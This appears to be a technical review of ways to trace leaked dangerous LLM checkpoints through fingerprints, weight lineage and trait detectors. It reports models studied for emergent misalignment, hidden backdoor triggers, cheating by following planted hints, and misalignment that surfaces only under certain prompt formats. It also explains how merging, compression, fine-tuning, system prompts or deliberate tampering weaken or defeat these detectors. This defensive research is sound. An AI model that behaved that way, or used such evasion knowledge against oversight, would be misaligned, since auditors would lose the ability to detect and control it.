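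Later attempts to reproduce this durability mostly failed. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, planted up to 1,024 of these pairs in each of three models. Too few survived further fine-tuning to identify the model in 17 of 18 settings. In 2026, Sun and colleagues planted 1,024 pairs in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and fine-tuned it on four datasets in turn. No pairs survived fine-tuning on any of the four.

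These failures are compatible with the 77% because the set-ups differed. Nasery and colleagues marked a pretrained base and checked a single token. Sun and colleagues used LoRA to mark a model that already followed instructions, took their prompts from a public dataset, and counted only exact matches. Even before the further fine-tuning, only 67% of their pairs worked on that model. But a dangerous research checkpoint is often a LoRA fine-tune of an instruction-trained model, so their set-up may be closer to what a registry would face.

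Other identifiers lasted better in the same 2026 tests. The private sentence patterns still appeared in at least 87% of answers after every fine-tune. An older scheme, which responds to a relation between two turns of a conversation, still worked in all 95 of its test cases. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most marked models kept their identifiers after fine-tuning on Alpaca and on a set of medical conversations.

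Gloaguen and colleagues spread the identifier over a whole topic instead of storing it in fixed answers. A secret key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the team trains the model to favour green ones slightly, but only when it writes in French. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, and a share g of n tokens in the answers turns out to be green, the test statistic is roughly

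z = (g − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ)/n)

A faint signal is enough if the examiner collects enough text. With γ at 25%, finding 28% green tokens among 10,000 gives a z-score of 6.9, which would almost never happen by chance. A thousand answers cost about $0.20 at the prices the team used, and the test recognised the marked model in all 18 of those fine-tuning settings. But when Sun and colleagues rebuilt this scheme with mathematics as the topic, it survived only one of four fine-tunes.

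Each team found that its own scheme was the most durable and that earlier ones did worse than first reported. A research team would be wise to ignore the published survival rates, fine-tune its own marked checkpoint in several ordinary ways, and measure how much of the identifier survives. Later changes to a model, including merging and deliberate tampering, can weaken or remove a planted identifier, so a suspect model that fails to match may still derive from the marked checkpoint.

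### Keeping the pairs secret

A match is good evidence only if nobody chose the pairs to fit the suspect. Someone could collect a harmless model's answers first and then present them as the secret pairs, which would guarantee a match. The registry can rule this out by recording the pairs, with a date, before the checkpoint leaves the lab.

Russinovich and colleagues offer a way to do this without a trusted registry. The team releasing the model hashes each prompt together with the complete set of prompts, and the last byte of the hash selects one of 256 listed answers. Anyone can repeat the computation, and changing one prompt changes the hashes for all of them, so the team can't freely choose an answer. If two parties claim the same model, the claim goes to the one whose identifier appears in the earliest public version.

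Even with this scheme, the prompts must remain secret until someone uses them. Anyone who obtains the pairs can train them into a harmless model, which will then match the planted identifier. The registry therefore needs to record who has seen each pair and should retire any that leak.

Testing a hosted model also reveals the prompts to its operator. Nasery and colleagues assume the worst case, in which a pair becomes public and useless after one test. At 20 prompts a test, 1,024 pairs would last 51 tests and 24,576 would last more than 1,200. A registry that downloads the weights and runs the suspect on its own computers doesn't reveal the prompts, so it can reuse the same 20 on every sibling it can download.

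When a model is hosted, the operator's hidden system prompt can also suppress the planted answers. In Sun and colleagues' tests, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 99.8% of the planted answers from the Nasery scheme under normal conditions, but only 5% when given a system prompt to think step by step. With the identifier from Russinovich and colleagues, all ten planted answers still appeared, probably because its training includes many different system prompts.

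### Marking the harmless control

A team may share its harmless control as well as the dangerous model. If both carry the same identifier, a match can't show which one a suspect model came from. If the team marks only the dangerous model, the identifier adds a second difference between the two, and the team can no longer be sure that the bad training data caused a difference in behaviour.

A sensible solution is to give the control its own identifier of the same size and kind. The team can use the same prompts for both models, training the dangerous one to give one candidate answer and the control to give another. Both models then get nearly identical extra training, and the team can tell them apart with a single set of prompts. Neither model's planted answers count as matches for the other.

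The same approach works for copies sent to different laboratories. Nasery and colleagues propose giving each copy a different random selection of pairs from a common pool, so the owner can tell which copy leaked. In simulations with 2,048 copies, they could nearly always identify a source even when three recipients had pooled their models, if each copy carried about 500 pairs.

### How the marking could disturb the experiment

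Most tests of whether an identifier is harmless measure benchmark scores, but a safety experiment may depend on subtler behaviour. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that the Nasery scheme trains a model to give inaccurate replies to general questions, which is uncomfortably close to what a study of honesty would investigate. Betley and colleagues produced broad misalignment with 6,000 examples of insecure code. An identifier that used 1,024 slightly wrong answers would involve about a sixth as many examples, and much milder ones. They may well have no effect, but the team would have to check.

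An identifier can interfere more directly with studies of hidden triggers. Russinovich and colleagues describe theirs as a benign backdoor because the model behaves normally until it receives a particular prompt. If a team shares a model like those in *Sleeper Agents* to test whether auditors can find its trigger, the auditors may find the identifier instead. A search through the weights, like Khilar's, might also pick out words from the identifier's secret prompts. An identifier spread over a topic such as French would avoid fixed prompts, but it would still change how the model writes about that topic.

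A team can limit the disturbance by running its main experiment on an unmarked model and marking only the copies that leave the lab. It would repeat its key measurements on a marked copy and publish any difference so that other laboratories could allow for it. It would also have to guard or delete the unmarked original, because no one could use the identifier to recognise that version if it leaked.

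## Copies, further fine-tunes, merges and retrained versions

A registry lists a checkpoint because it is dangerous, but the tests described so far check whether a model descends from that checkpoint. Descent and danger often go together, but a descendant can be harmless, and a model can be dangerous without being a descendant.

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Descends from the listed checkpoint | A compressed copy | A copy that someone trained further until the trait disappeared |
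| Does not descend from it | A model that another team trained on the same data | An ordinary sibling |

A perfect test for descent flags both models in the top row and neither in the bottom row, so it would wrongly flag the repaired copy and miss the other team's model.

### Descendants that have lost the trait

Removing emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that Betley and colleagues produced with insecure code, may take very little training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained it further on secure code. After 120 examples of secure code, 0.1% of its answers to a set of test questions were misaligned, a single ambiguous answer. Training it instead on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, left 0.5% of answers misaligned. However, some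 other kinds of bad behaviour were still more common than normal after more training.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give a reason to doubt such quick cures. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to cure the model, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the team matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again. This shows that a superficial feature of the data can make a cure look faster and more lasting than it is, though it doesn't refute the GPT-4o result, since the team used one base model and eight test questions.

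A model can also pass the usual tests and still have the trait. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful conversation. After the full 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But with a system prompt that required each answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure-code data, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the prompt. An examiner using that prompt would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. An examiner who didn't know about the insecure-code data would have little reason to try that prompt.

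Later training can bring a suppressed trait back. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the hint changed 70.3% of correct answers to the planted wrong one. Fine-tuning on 1,000 corrected examples reduced this to 5.9%. The team then trained the repaired models further, on either the original cheating data or unrelated reasoning problems, and found that ordinary fine-tuning had often left the cheating easy to reactivate. Their own method trains a model to recover from half-finished bad answers, and its suppression lasted longer in most settings.

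(The original GPT-OSS-20B, before anyone taught it to cheat, followed the hint 26.1% of the time. An investigator can only call a trait "gone" by comparison with the base, which may never have been at zero.)

A registry could therefore keep a repaired descendant on its list and record it as harmless in the tests it has passed. Models derived from that descendant may need testing again.

### Dangerous models that do not descend from the checkpoint

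A second team can produce a model with the same trait using only the training data, or similar data. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote new datasets of bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Each subject had 6,000 questions, with one set of obviously wrong answers and another of subtly wrong ones. Training GPT-4o on any of these sets made it broadly misaligned, and the team repeated each run with three random seeds. None of these models was built from the one Betley and colleagues made.

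A model fine-tuned on a mix of harmful and ordinary data may not look dangerous at first. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate was 22.3% with the Python-string prompt.

The same study also found misaligned answers in a control that this kind of research relies on. Betley and colleagues had found no broad misalignment in models trained on insecure code that users had requested for a class. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on that dataset and put a similar classroom request around the test questions, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o. A registry that uses such controls as examples of harmless siblings should check them with prompts that resemble their training data.

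### What ordinary changes do to a match

Compressing a model can greatly reduce the cosine between its weight difference and the original's, although its ancestry is unchanged. Suppose fine-tuning moved the weights by 1% of their size and rounding to 4 bits moved them by another 8% in an unrelated direction. The copy's cosine with the listed checkpoint is then 1/√(1 + 8²), or 0.12, without any further training, but p, which estimates how many copies of the listed ΔW the suspect contains, stays at about 1.

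Rounding can also create false resemblances. Two siblings have nearly equal weights, so rounding them to the same coarse format gives them much of the same error. If a registry listed only a compressed version of its checkpoint, harmless siblings in that format could look like relatives of the listed model. It is safer to list the checkpoint at full precision and to compress the control siblings in the same way as the suspect. The registry can also run popular conversion tools on the listed checkpoint and store a hash of each resulting matrix. If a tool rounds the same way every time, an ordinary copy converted with it will match every hash.

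Further fine-tuning weakens the match according to how far it moves the weights, regardless of its effect on the trait. If a short repair moved the weights a tenth as far as the original training did, in an unrelated direction, the repaired model's cosine with the listed checkpoint would be 0.995. It would look almost exactly like a dangerous copy. Long training on mathematics or customer service could reduce the cosine to 0.1 even if nobody had tried to remove the trait. The score is therefore no evidence of whether the trait is still there.

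Merging dilutes the match. Let ΔL be the listed checkpoint's weight difference and ΔH that of a harmless fine-tune, with equal length and unrelated directions. A merge of 20% of the first and 80% of the second has

ΔS = 0.2 ΔL + 0.8 ΔH

If both lengths are 1, the inner product with ΔL is 0.2 and the length of ΔS is √(0.2² + 0.8²), or 0.825. The cosine is 0.2/0.825 = 0.24.

| Share of the listed update | Cosine with the listed update | p |
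|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A cosine of 0.24 is ambiguous because two models trained separately on the same data can have one that high. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* found cosines of 0.14 to 0.24 for such repeat runs, though on image-and-text models. The value p doesn't resolve the ambiguity, since a repeat run of the same length with a cosine of 0.24 also has a p of 0.24.

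An investigator who can find the other parent can do much better by finding the amounts a and b that bring aΔL + bΔH closest to ΔS. For a simple 20/80 merge, a is 0.2, b is 0.8, and almost nothing is left over. For a separately trained model with a cosine of 0.24 to ΔL and no relation to ΔH, 97% of the length of ΔS is left over. This works only if the other parent is public and nobody has trained the merge much further, and more complicated merging recipes would fit less closely. The investigator would still have to test the model's behaviour to learn whether a fifth of the update is enough to carry the trait.

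In distillation, a new model learns to imitate the listed checkpoint's answers. This leaves no copied weights to find, so even a new model built on the same base counts as a sibling. It may still pick up the trait. In the OpenAI experiments, the fine-tuned models learned their misbehaviour from bad advice written by another language model, which the team had instructed to be wrong.

### A fingerprint based on refusals

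Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, measured how several of these changes affect a fingerprint taken from a model's internal activity. Chat models usually refuse harmful requests, and their activations differ between requests they should refuse and requests they should answer. The method runs about 5,000 prompts of each kind through the model. For each layer it averages the activations at the last token of the prompt, giving μ(harmful) and μ(harmless), and computes

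r = (μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)) / ‖μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)‖

A model's refusal vector is the average of r over the middle layers, and the similarity between two models is the cosine between their refusal vectors.

The team tested 76 derivatives of six base models and assigned every one to the right family. The margin measures how clearly the right family beat the others.

| Change | Correct family | Average margin |
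|---|---|---|
| Compression | 100% | 0.951 |
| LoRA adapter | 100% | 0.842 |
| Other fine-tuning | 100% | 0.823 |
| Merging | 100% | 0.796 |

Merges had the smallest margin, but it was still wide. Independently trained models had similarities close to zero, so families were easy to tell apart with this method.

It was not tested on such a choice between siblings, and the scores suggest that it would do badly. Xu and Sheng compared several derivatives of Llama 3.1 8B with one another. A compressed copy, an adapter, a fine-tune and a merge had similarities of 0.69 to 0.95, although none of the four seems to descend from another. In a related test across seven base models, merges scored 0.67 to 0.79 against their own base. If a merge of the listed checkpoint scored that low against the checkpoint, no threshold would separate the merge from the siblings, a problem AWM also has.

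Refusals may be a poor way to detect emergent misalignment, because it mostly appears in answers to innocent questions. Rao and colleagues tried a standard set of harmful requests on their misaligned models and saw no strong signal. The fingerprint is more useful for spotting models whose refusals someone has broken. Two such models had similarities of about 0.5 with their base, well below those of ordinary derivatives but far above those of unrelated models.

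### Parents, children and siblings in the weights

Weights can often show which of several related models is the parent. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) describes the earlier method, MoTHer, which links the models whose weights are closest together. To decide which model in a link is the parent, it uses kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains. Fine-tuning tends to reduce the number of extreme weights, so the model with the higher kurtosis is probably the parent. MoTHer then finds the tree that best fits all the distances and directions.

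The distance rule works because siblings are usually further from each other than from their parent. If two fine-tunes each move a distance of 1 from the base in unrelated directions, they end up √2, or about 1.41, apart. Horwitz and colleagues confirmed this for three image models trained identically except for the seed. On a collection of 105 fully fine-tuned image models, MoTHer found the right parent 94% of the time. It lost less than 1% of its accuracy when half the models were compressed by rounding their weights.

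For a registry, the rule amounts to asking whether the suspect is closer to the listed checkpoint or to the base. The squared distance to the listed checkpoint is

‖ΔS − ΔL‖² = ‖ΔS‖² − 2⟨ΔS, ΔL⟩ + ‖ΔL‖²

and the squared distance to the base is ‖ΔS‖². The first is smaller exactly when ⟨ΔS, ΔL⟩ is more than half of ‖ΔL‖², which is the same as p > ½. (MoTHer averages its distances over layers, so the match with p is only approximate.) This explains which cases the rule gets right. A further-trained descendant has a p near 1 and passes. A repeat run at 0.24 fails, as it should. The 20% merge also fails, and the rule would assign it to its harmless parent.

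Horwitz and colleagues designed MoTHer for models with a single parent and tried merges only in a preliminary experiment. In their test on five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, MoTHer made one error, classifying version 1.4 as a descendant of version 1.3 when the two are siblings. This kind of error matters most when telling a dangerous fine-tune apart from harmless models built on the same base.

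### Building the tree from likelihoods

Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, recover parents and children without the weights. (They call their methods TRACE-Set and TRACE-Edge, which have nothing to do with the Trace score of Chen and colleagues.) The investigator supplies a prompt x and an answer y, and the interface returns the probability that model m gives to each token of that answer. The average log-likelihood is

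S_m(x, y) = (1/|y|) Σᵢ log p_m(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Fine-tuning on a task raises this number for the task's training examples, and a child inherits most of the increase from its parent. For each task τ, the method computes the likelihood deviation δ_τ(f → m), the average of S_m − S_f over a set of example prompts and answers called probes. The deviation is positive if m fits the task better than f does.

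If f is the parent of m, the deviation should be large for the one task that m learned last and close to zero for all the others. TRACE-Edge turns this into a score:

s(f → m) = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|)

Here δ₁ and δ₂ are the largest and second-largest deviations, and δ_min is the smallest. Suppose a base was fine-tuned on mathematics and then on translation to produce model m, and each step added the amounts below.

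| Candidate parent of m | Mathematics | Translation | Summarising | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its parent, trained on mathematics | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The base, its grandparent | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Its own child, trained further on summarising | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| A model on another branch, trained on summarising | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

The real parent scores highest. The grandparent loses points because m has learned two tasks since then. The child and the model on the other branch lose points because each has learned something that m has not. After scoring every ordered pair, TRACE-Edge finds the directed tree with the highest total score.

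The score can pick the wrong parent when one task raises likelihoods far more than the others. If the mathematics step had added 2 instead of 0.8, the base would score 1.5, more than the real parent. Ogawa and colleagues report that their mathematics dataset had a much larger effect than their other tasks.

The team built 25 trees from three base models and seven tasks, using rank-8 LoRA for each step. Most trees had seven models: the base, two children and four grandchildren. The main measure was parent-match accuracy, the share of models whose parent was identified correctly. Random guessing would be right for about one model in six.

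| Method | Training examples as probes | New examples of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Edge | 0.740 | 0.558 |
| TRACE-Set | 0.837 | 0.500 |
| Tree built from next-word agreement | 0.620 | 0.507 |
| Naming the base as everyone's parent | 0.317 | 0.317 |

TRACE-Set lists the tasks on which each model clearly beats the base, and looks for a parent whose list is one task shorter. It does best with the training examples but loses its advantage without them, mainly because likelihoods mostly reflect whether a model has seen particular examples, and the traces of earlier training fade first. The deviation had the right sign for 92% of the tasks that a model's ancestors had learned when measured on the training examples, but for 46% when measured on new ones. With new examples, TRACE-Edge named the right parent only 23% of the time on the trees built from Llama 3.1 8B, which is worse than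 always naming the base.

Even at 0.74, about one parent in four is wrong, in trees where every candidate is present. When the team used the distance between weights instead, they recovered every link on every tree, though not its direction, so this is the better method for an investigator who has the weights.

Parent-match accuracy is stricter than a registry needs because it counts only a model's direct parent as correct. For a registry, a grandchild of the listed checkpoint counts as a hit, just as a child does. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* also treats it as a false claim if someone presents a model's grandparent as its parent.

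The assumptions are harder to satisfy. Ogawa and colleagues assume that the investigator knows every task used in the tree, that the tree includes every model, and that no model is a merge. A registry has the listed checkpoint's training data, so it can use the better kind of probe for that one task. But it won't have the private training data for thousands of sibling models, or a complete set of those models. Since the method always assigns a parent, it will assign the wrong one to any suspect whose real parent is missing.

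The method would also struggle to distinguish between models trained separately on the same data. Suppose a second team repeats the listed checkpoint's training on the same base, and somebody then fine-tunes one of the two resulting models on translation. Both candidates have learned the same dangerous task, so the suspect should show the same single increase over each of them, for translation, and the two should get nearly the same score. The method could tell that the suspect came from a model with that training, but could do little better than guess which one. Comparing the weights could identify the right one, and so perhaps could a record of the order in which each team used its training data.

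## Checking whether a model has the dangerous trait

Knowing what a suspect model was built from is not enough to tell how it behaves, so the investigator also has to test for the dangerous trait itself. Each available test covers one kind of trait: missing refusals, training to comply with harmful requests, broad misalignment, or a hidden trigger. A model with one of these traits can look normal on a test for another.

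### Models that no longer refuse

Abliteration, which edits a model's weights to remove its refusals, is the easiest of these traits to find on public websites. In *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, Hurtado (2026) reports that abliterated versions appear within days of a major release. Hurtado tests for them with two signals, both measured against an attested base.

The first signal comes from the model's activations. Hurtado runs 500 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts through the base and finds the direction r that separates the two kinds, much as Xu and Sheng do. For any model, the gap is how far apart its average activations for the two kinds of prompt lie along r, averaged over the middle third of the layers. The signal is

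ρ = gap(suspect) / gap(base)

It is near 1 if the suspect still reacts to harmful requests as the base does, and it falls towards 0 as the refusals disappear.

The second signal needs only the weights. For each of two kinds of matrix in the same layers, it measures how much of the weight difference lies along a single direction:

E₁ = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²)

Here the σ's are the singular values of ΔW. For one matrix, E₁ is the reciprocal of the stable rank that Altaf used. A change along one direction gives an E₁ of 1, and a change spread evenly over sixteen directions gives 1/16. Abliteration usually alters a matrix along one direction or a few, so it scores high.

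The combined score is s = z(−ρ) + z(E₁), where z counts standard deviations above the average of a reference population. Each signal covers cases the other misses. Some tools remove refusals along several directions at once, but ρ follows only one. Some reasoning models decide whether to refuse while writing out their reasoning, after the point where Hurtado measures ρ. E₁ stays high in both cases.

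Hurtado tried the test on 57 public models that had lost their refusals and 37 harmless ones (26 fine-tunes, nine merges and two instruction-trained versions). The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and from a group of Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek. To see whether a threshold carries over to new models, Hurtado set it using all but one family, applied it to the family left out, and repeated this for each family.

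| Signal | AUROC | True-positive rate, held-out families | False-positive rate, held-out families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations (ρ) | 0.84 | 83% | 27% |
| Weights (E₁) | 0.90 | 72% | 11% |
| Both | 0.95 | 90% | 11% |

Among 1,000 harmless siblings, the test would wrongly flag about 110, but the 95% interval for the combined false-positive rate runs from 3% to 22%, so the number could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 220. When Hurtado set the threshold on the whole sample, the test flagged three of the 26 fine-tunes and two of the nine merges. Hurtado concludes that the false alarms concentrate in merges, but if the test had flagged one merge fewer, the two rates would have been about the same.

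Comparing the suspect with its base improves detection a lot. In held-out families, ρ caught 83% of the abliterated models, while an older scan that applies a fixed cut-off to the suspect's activations, without a reference model, caught 35%.

### Why the weight signal cannot tell removal from reinforcement

The weight signal does not depend on the direction of a change. Suppose one person edits a matrix by adding D, which weakens refusals, and another adds −D, which strengthens them. D and −D have the same singular values, so both edits have the same E₁.

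Hurtado confirmed the problem with a real model by training refusals back into an abliterated model. The resulting model still had an E₁ of 1.0, even though it refused every harmful request, compared with 12% for the version without this training. Checking whether the weight change lined up with the refusal direction didn't help, because strengthening refusals also changes the weights along that direction.

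The activation signal should lower such a model's combined score, since its ρ would be high. Nobody knows whether the score would fall below the threshold often enough, because none of the 37 harmless models had received extra safety training. Hurtado therefore calls the 11% optimistic for such models. They would be submitted to a registry regularly, because safety researchers make them on purpose and repaired copies of listed checkpoints also belong to this group.

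One of Hurtado's control experiments suggests that harmless edits can cause false alarms. Hurtado removed a direction at right angles to r from a model's weights. The model kept refusing and its ρ stayed at about 0.99, but E₁ was 1.0 and the combined score still flagged it. The main evaluation contains few negatives this hard. Hurtado fully processed 71 models from the collection but excluded the 14 that still refused. Any edited models among them would have been harder negatives than ordinary fine-tunes.

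Someone who controls a model's weights and knows the test can also defeat it, so Hurtado recommends using the test to decide which models a person should look at.

### Models trained to comply with harmful requests

A test can tell strengthening from weakening if it compares the weight difference with examples of both. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, do this for models fine-tuned to answer harmful requests. (They call their method TRACE. It has no connection with the methods of Chen and colleagues or Ogawa and colleagues that have nearly the same name.)

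For each base, the team trains reference models of three kinds. The first kind learns to comply with harmful requests, the second learns to refuse them, and the third learns ordinary tasks such as mathematics and coding. Averaging the weight differences within each kind gives three prototypes, μ_C, μ_S and μ_B. The average of the last two, μ_N, stands for harmless training in general. The method then looks for the amounts of μ_C and μ_N that best reproduce the suspect's weight difference:

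ΔS ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N, with neither amount below zero

The score is the harmful share of the total:

s_H = γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the best fit is 0.3 of the harmful prototype and 0.6 of the harmless one, s_H is 0.33. That doesn't mean that a third of the training data was harmful, only that the suspect lies about a third of the way towards the harmful prototype.

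The most informative experiment used matched pairs of models. Both models in a pair saw the same harmful prompts and harmless examples in the same order, with the same random seed. One learned to comply with the harmful prompts and the other to refuse them. Across four bases of 7 to 8 billion parameters, s_H separated the compliant models from the refusing ones with an AUROC of 0.988.

This result seems to conflict with Altaf's finding that a model trained on real preferences overlapped with a scrambled control almost as much as with a repeat of itself. But Altaf's measure ignored which way each model pushed along a shared direction, and s_H depends on that. The models in Bao and colleagues' pairs also differed more in training than Altaf's did, because they learned opposite behaviour. The result is encouraging for a registry that has to tell a dangerous checkpoint from the harmless control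 built by the same team.

Bao and colleagues also varied how much of the training data was harmful. The table gives the AUROC against models with no harmful training and against matched models that learned to refuse.

| Harmful share of training data | Against harmless fine-tunes | Against matched refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.718 | 0.843 |
| 2% | 0.843 | 0.955 |
| 5% | 0.995 | 0.998 |
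| 10% and above | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The datasets in the main experiments had only 100 examples, so 1% is a single harmful example, and it is surprising that one example leaves any trace. In a larger test with 10,000 examples from 13 varied sources, the score still rose steadily with the harmful share. The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because at the lower shares they rest on ten harmful and ten harmless models per base, too few to reveal a false-positive rate of a few per cent.

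The team also trained all the harmless models itself, using similar methods and a handful of datasets. In a registry, models built on the same base include role-play models, translations, merges and models trained with reinforcement learning. The team lists reinforcement learning and training in several stages as untested. The reference models must share the suspect model's base, but four to eight of each kind worked nearly as well as sixteen.

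A high s_H is a more reliable sign of the kind of training a model had than of how badly it behaves. Across 300 models, the score's rank correlation with the success rate of standard attacks was between 0.72 and 0.93, depending on the base. After the team allowed for the kind and amount of training, a comparable correlation was 0.52 for Llama, about 0.3 for Qwen and OLMo, and −0.18 for Mistral.

### Why a perfect ranking can still flag every harmless model

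An investigator needs a threshold as well as a ranking to conclude that a particular model has the dangerous trait, and a test with a perfect AUROC can still have a useless threshold.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, provide a clear example. Their test looks for the broad misbehaviour that Betley and colleagues discovered. It begins with seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, the team runs the original model with instructions to show the trait and with instructions to do the opposite. The difference between the average activations gives a direction. The test then has three steps:

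1. Run 115 neutral prompts through the fine-tuned model and average its activations.
2. Measure how far that average has moved from the original model's along each of the seven directions.
3. Use those seven numbers to predict what share of the model's answers would be misaligned, and flag the model if the prediction exceeds 6%.

The team trains the predictor on fine-tunes whose misalignment it has already measured by asking them questions. It tested its best predictor, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), on checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) from 36 runs on data excluded from the predictor's training. The predictor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones.

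In a further experiment, the team fine-tuned four models on stories about extreme sports, once with reckless stories and once with careful ones written for the same prompts. These are the results for a simpler, linear predictor:

| Base | AUROC | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.999 | 0 of 26 | 7 of 52 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.000 | 0 of 33 | 45 of 45 |
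| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.993 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 | 0 of 29 | 1 of 49 |

On Mistral, every dangerous checkpoint scored above every safe one, but the test also flagged all 45 safe ones. The test detected none of the dangerous checkpoints on Qwen, even though their scores ranked them almost perfectly above the safe ones.

Suppose, for example, that the predictor gives three safe models scores of 7%, 8% and 9%, and three dangerous ones 15%, 18% and 20%. Every dangerous model outranks every safe one, so the AUROC is 1.0, but the test flags all six models because their scores all exceed the 6% threshold. If every score were 15 points lower, the AUROC would still be 1.0, but the highest score would be 5% and the test would miss all three dangerous models. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show that they have all shifted.

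The shift shows up when the team pools the four bases. The linear predictor's AUROC is at least 0.993 on each base separately but only 0.951 on all four together, because a safe Mistral checkpoint can score above a dangerous Qwen one. Averaging the separate AUROCs hides this problem. Bao and colleagues report such averages because, they say, their scores aren't comparable between bases. They also found that changing the training recipe could shift the scale of s_H even on one base.

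A threshold of about 12% would separate the six invented models perfectly, but an investigator can choose it only after seeing scores from models of known behaviour. Nghiem and colleagues had this problem when they moved from LoRA to full fine-tuning. The random forest still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.93, but at the old threshold it missed 22% of the dangerous ones. Lowering the threshold to 3.5% cut that to 9%, but the team had to know which checkpoints were dangerous to find the new value. Even rewording the instructions used to find the seven directions raised the share of dangerous checkpoints missed from 1.8% to 8.8%, while the AUROC barely changed.

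A registry would therefore have to set a threshold for each base, using siblings whose behaviour somebody has checked. The siblings should also be finished models. Of the 251 safe checkpoints in the main experiment, 156 came from training on a single dataset of number sequences. The other 95 were early snapshots from runs that later produced dangerous models, and all five false alarms came from these. The 2% false-positive rate is a good result for monitoring a training run, but it is not an estimate of the rate across thousands of finished siblings made for different purposes.

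### Hidden triggers

Questioning a model rarely reveals backdoors, such as the hidden triggers in *Sleeper Agents*, so a test that examines only the weights would be especially useful for detecting them.

The best published result comes from Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*. They examine LoRA adapters, the small files that hold B and A before anyone adds them to the base. In one late layer, they compute the weight difference of each of the four attention matrices and reduce it to five numbers:

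- its largest singular value
- its overall size
- the largest singular value's share of the sum of all of them
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few dominate
- its kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are extreme

A simple classifier learns to recognise backdoors from the resulting 20 numbers. The idea is that a rule of the form "if you see this, output that" needs only a narrow change, which should concentrate the weight difference in a few directions.

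The team trained a separate classifier for each of three bases with 2 to 3 billion parameters, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per base. The classifiers made no mistakes on 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters per base. However, the new poisoned adapters used the same two triggers as the training examples, and the new clean ones came from datasets already represented in training. The most useful of the five numbers also differed between bases, so a classifier trained for one base would probably not work on another.

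Results on larger models are much weaker. Bao and colleagues planted a trigger for toxic answers in their four base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their score, s_H, had an AUROC of 0.232, so clean models usually scored as more harmful than backdoored ones. They then trained 24 backdoored reference models per base and added a prototype for this attack, which raised the AUROC to 0.721. Two other weight-based detectors had AUROCs of 0.565 and 0.456.

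Even the AUROC of 0.721 is unimpressive. It is the average of 0.990 on Qwen and 0.563 to 0.719 on the other three bases. Reversing the original score would have given 0.768, although an investigator would have had no reason to reverse it before seeing the results. With eight reference models instead of 24, the AUROC was only about 0.35. Adding the prototype also made the test slightly worse at its original task, lowering the AUROC from 0.911 to 0.875 on models trained like the references.

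The difference between the two studies doesn't prove that size is the cause, because they also used different attacks, detectors and numbers of training examples, and Bao and colleagues' adapters changed only two of the four attention matrices. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested several bases and found a hint that size matters. Its detection signal is stronger in the feed-forward matrices, which process each word separately, than in the attention matrices. This gap was smaller in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen than in a 1.5-billion Qwen or a 1-billion Llama. However, the detector needed a different feature to work on the Llama, and the Llama result is based on only three clean and three poisoned adapters. Detection seems to weaken in larger models, but the evidence is limited.

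A registry has an advantage over the makers of these general detectors because it knows which backdoor it is looking for. Models from repeat training runs by the team that made the listed checkpoint could serve as references for that trigger. The registry can also send the trigger to the suspect model.

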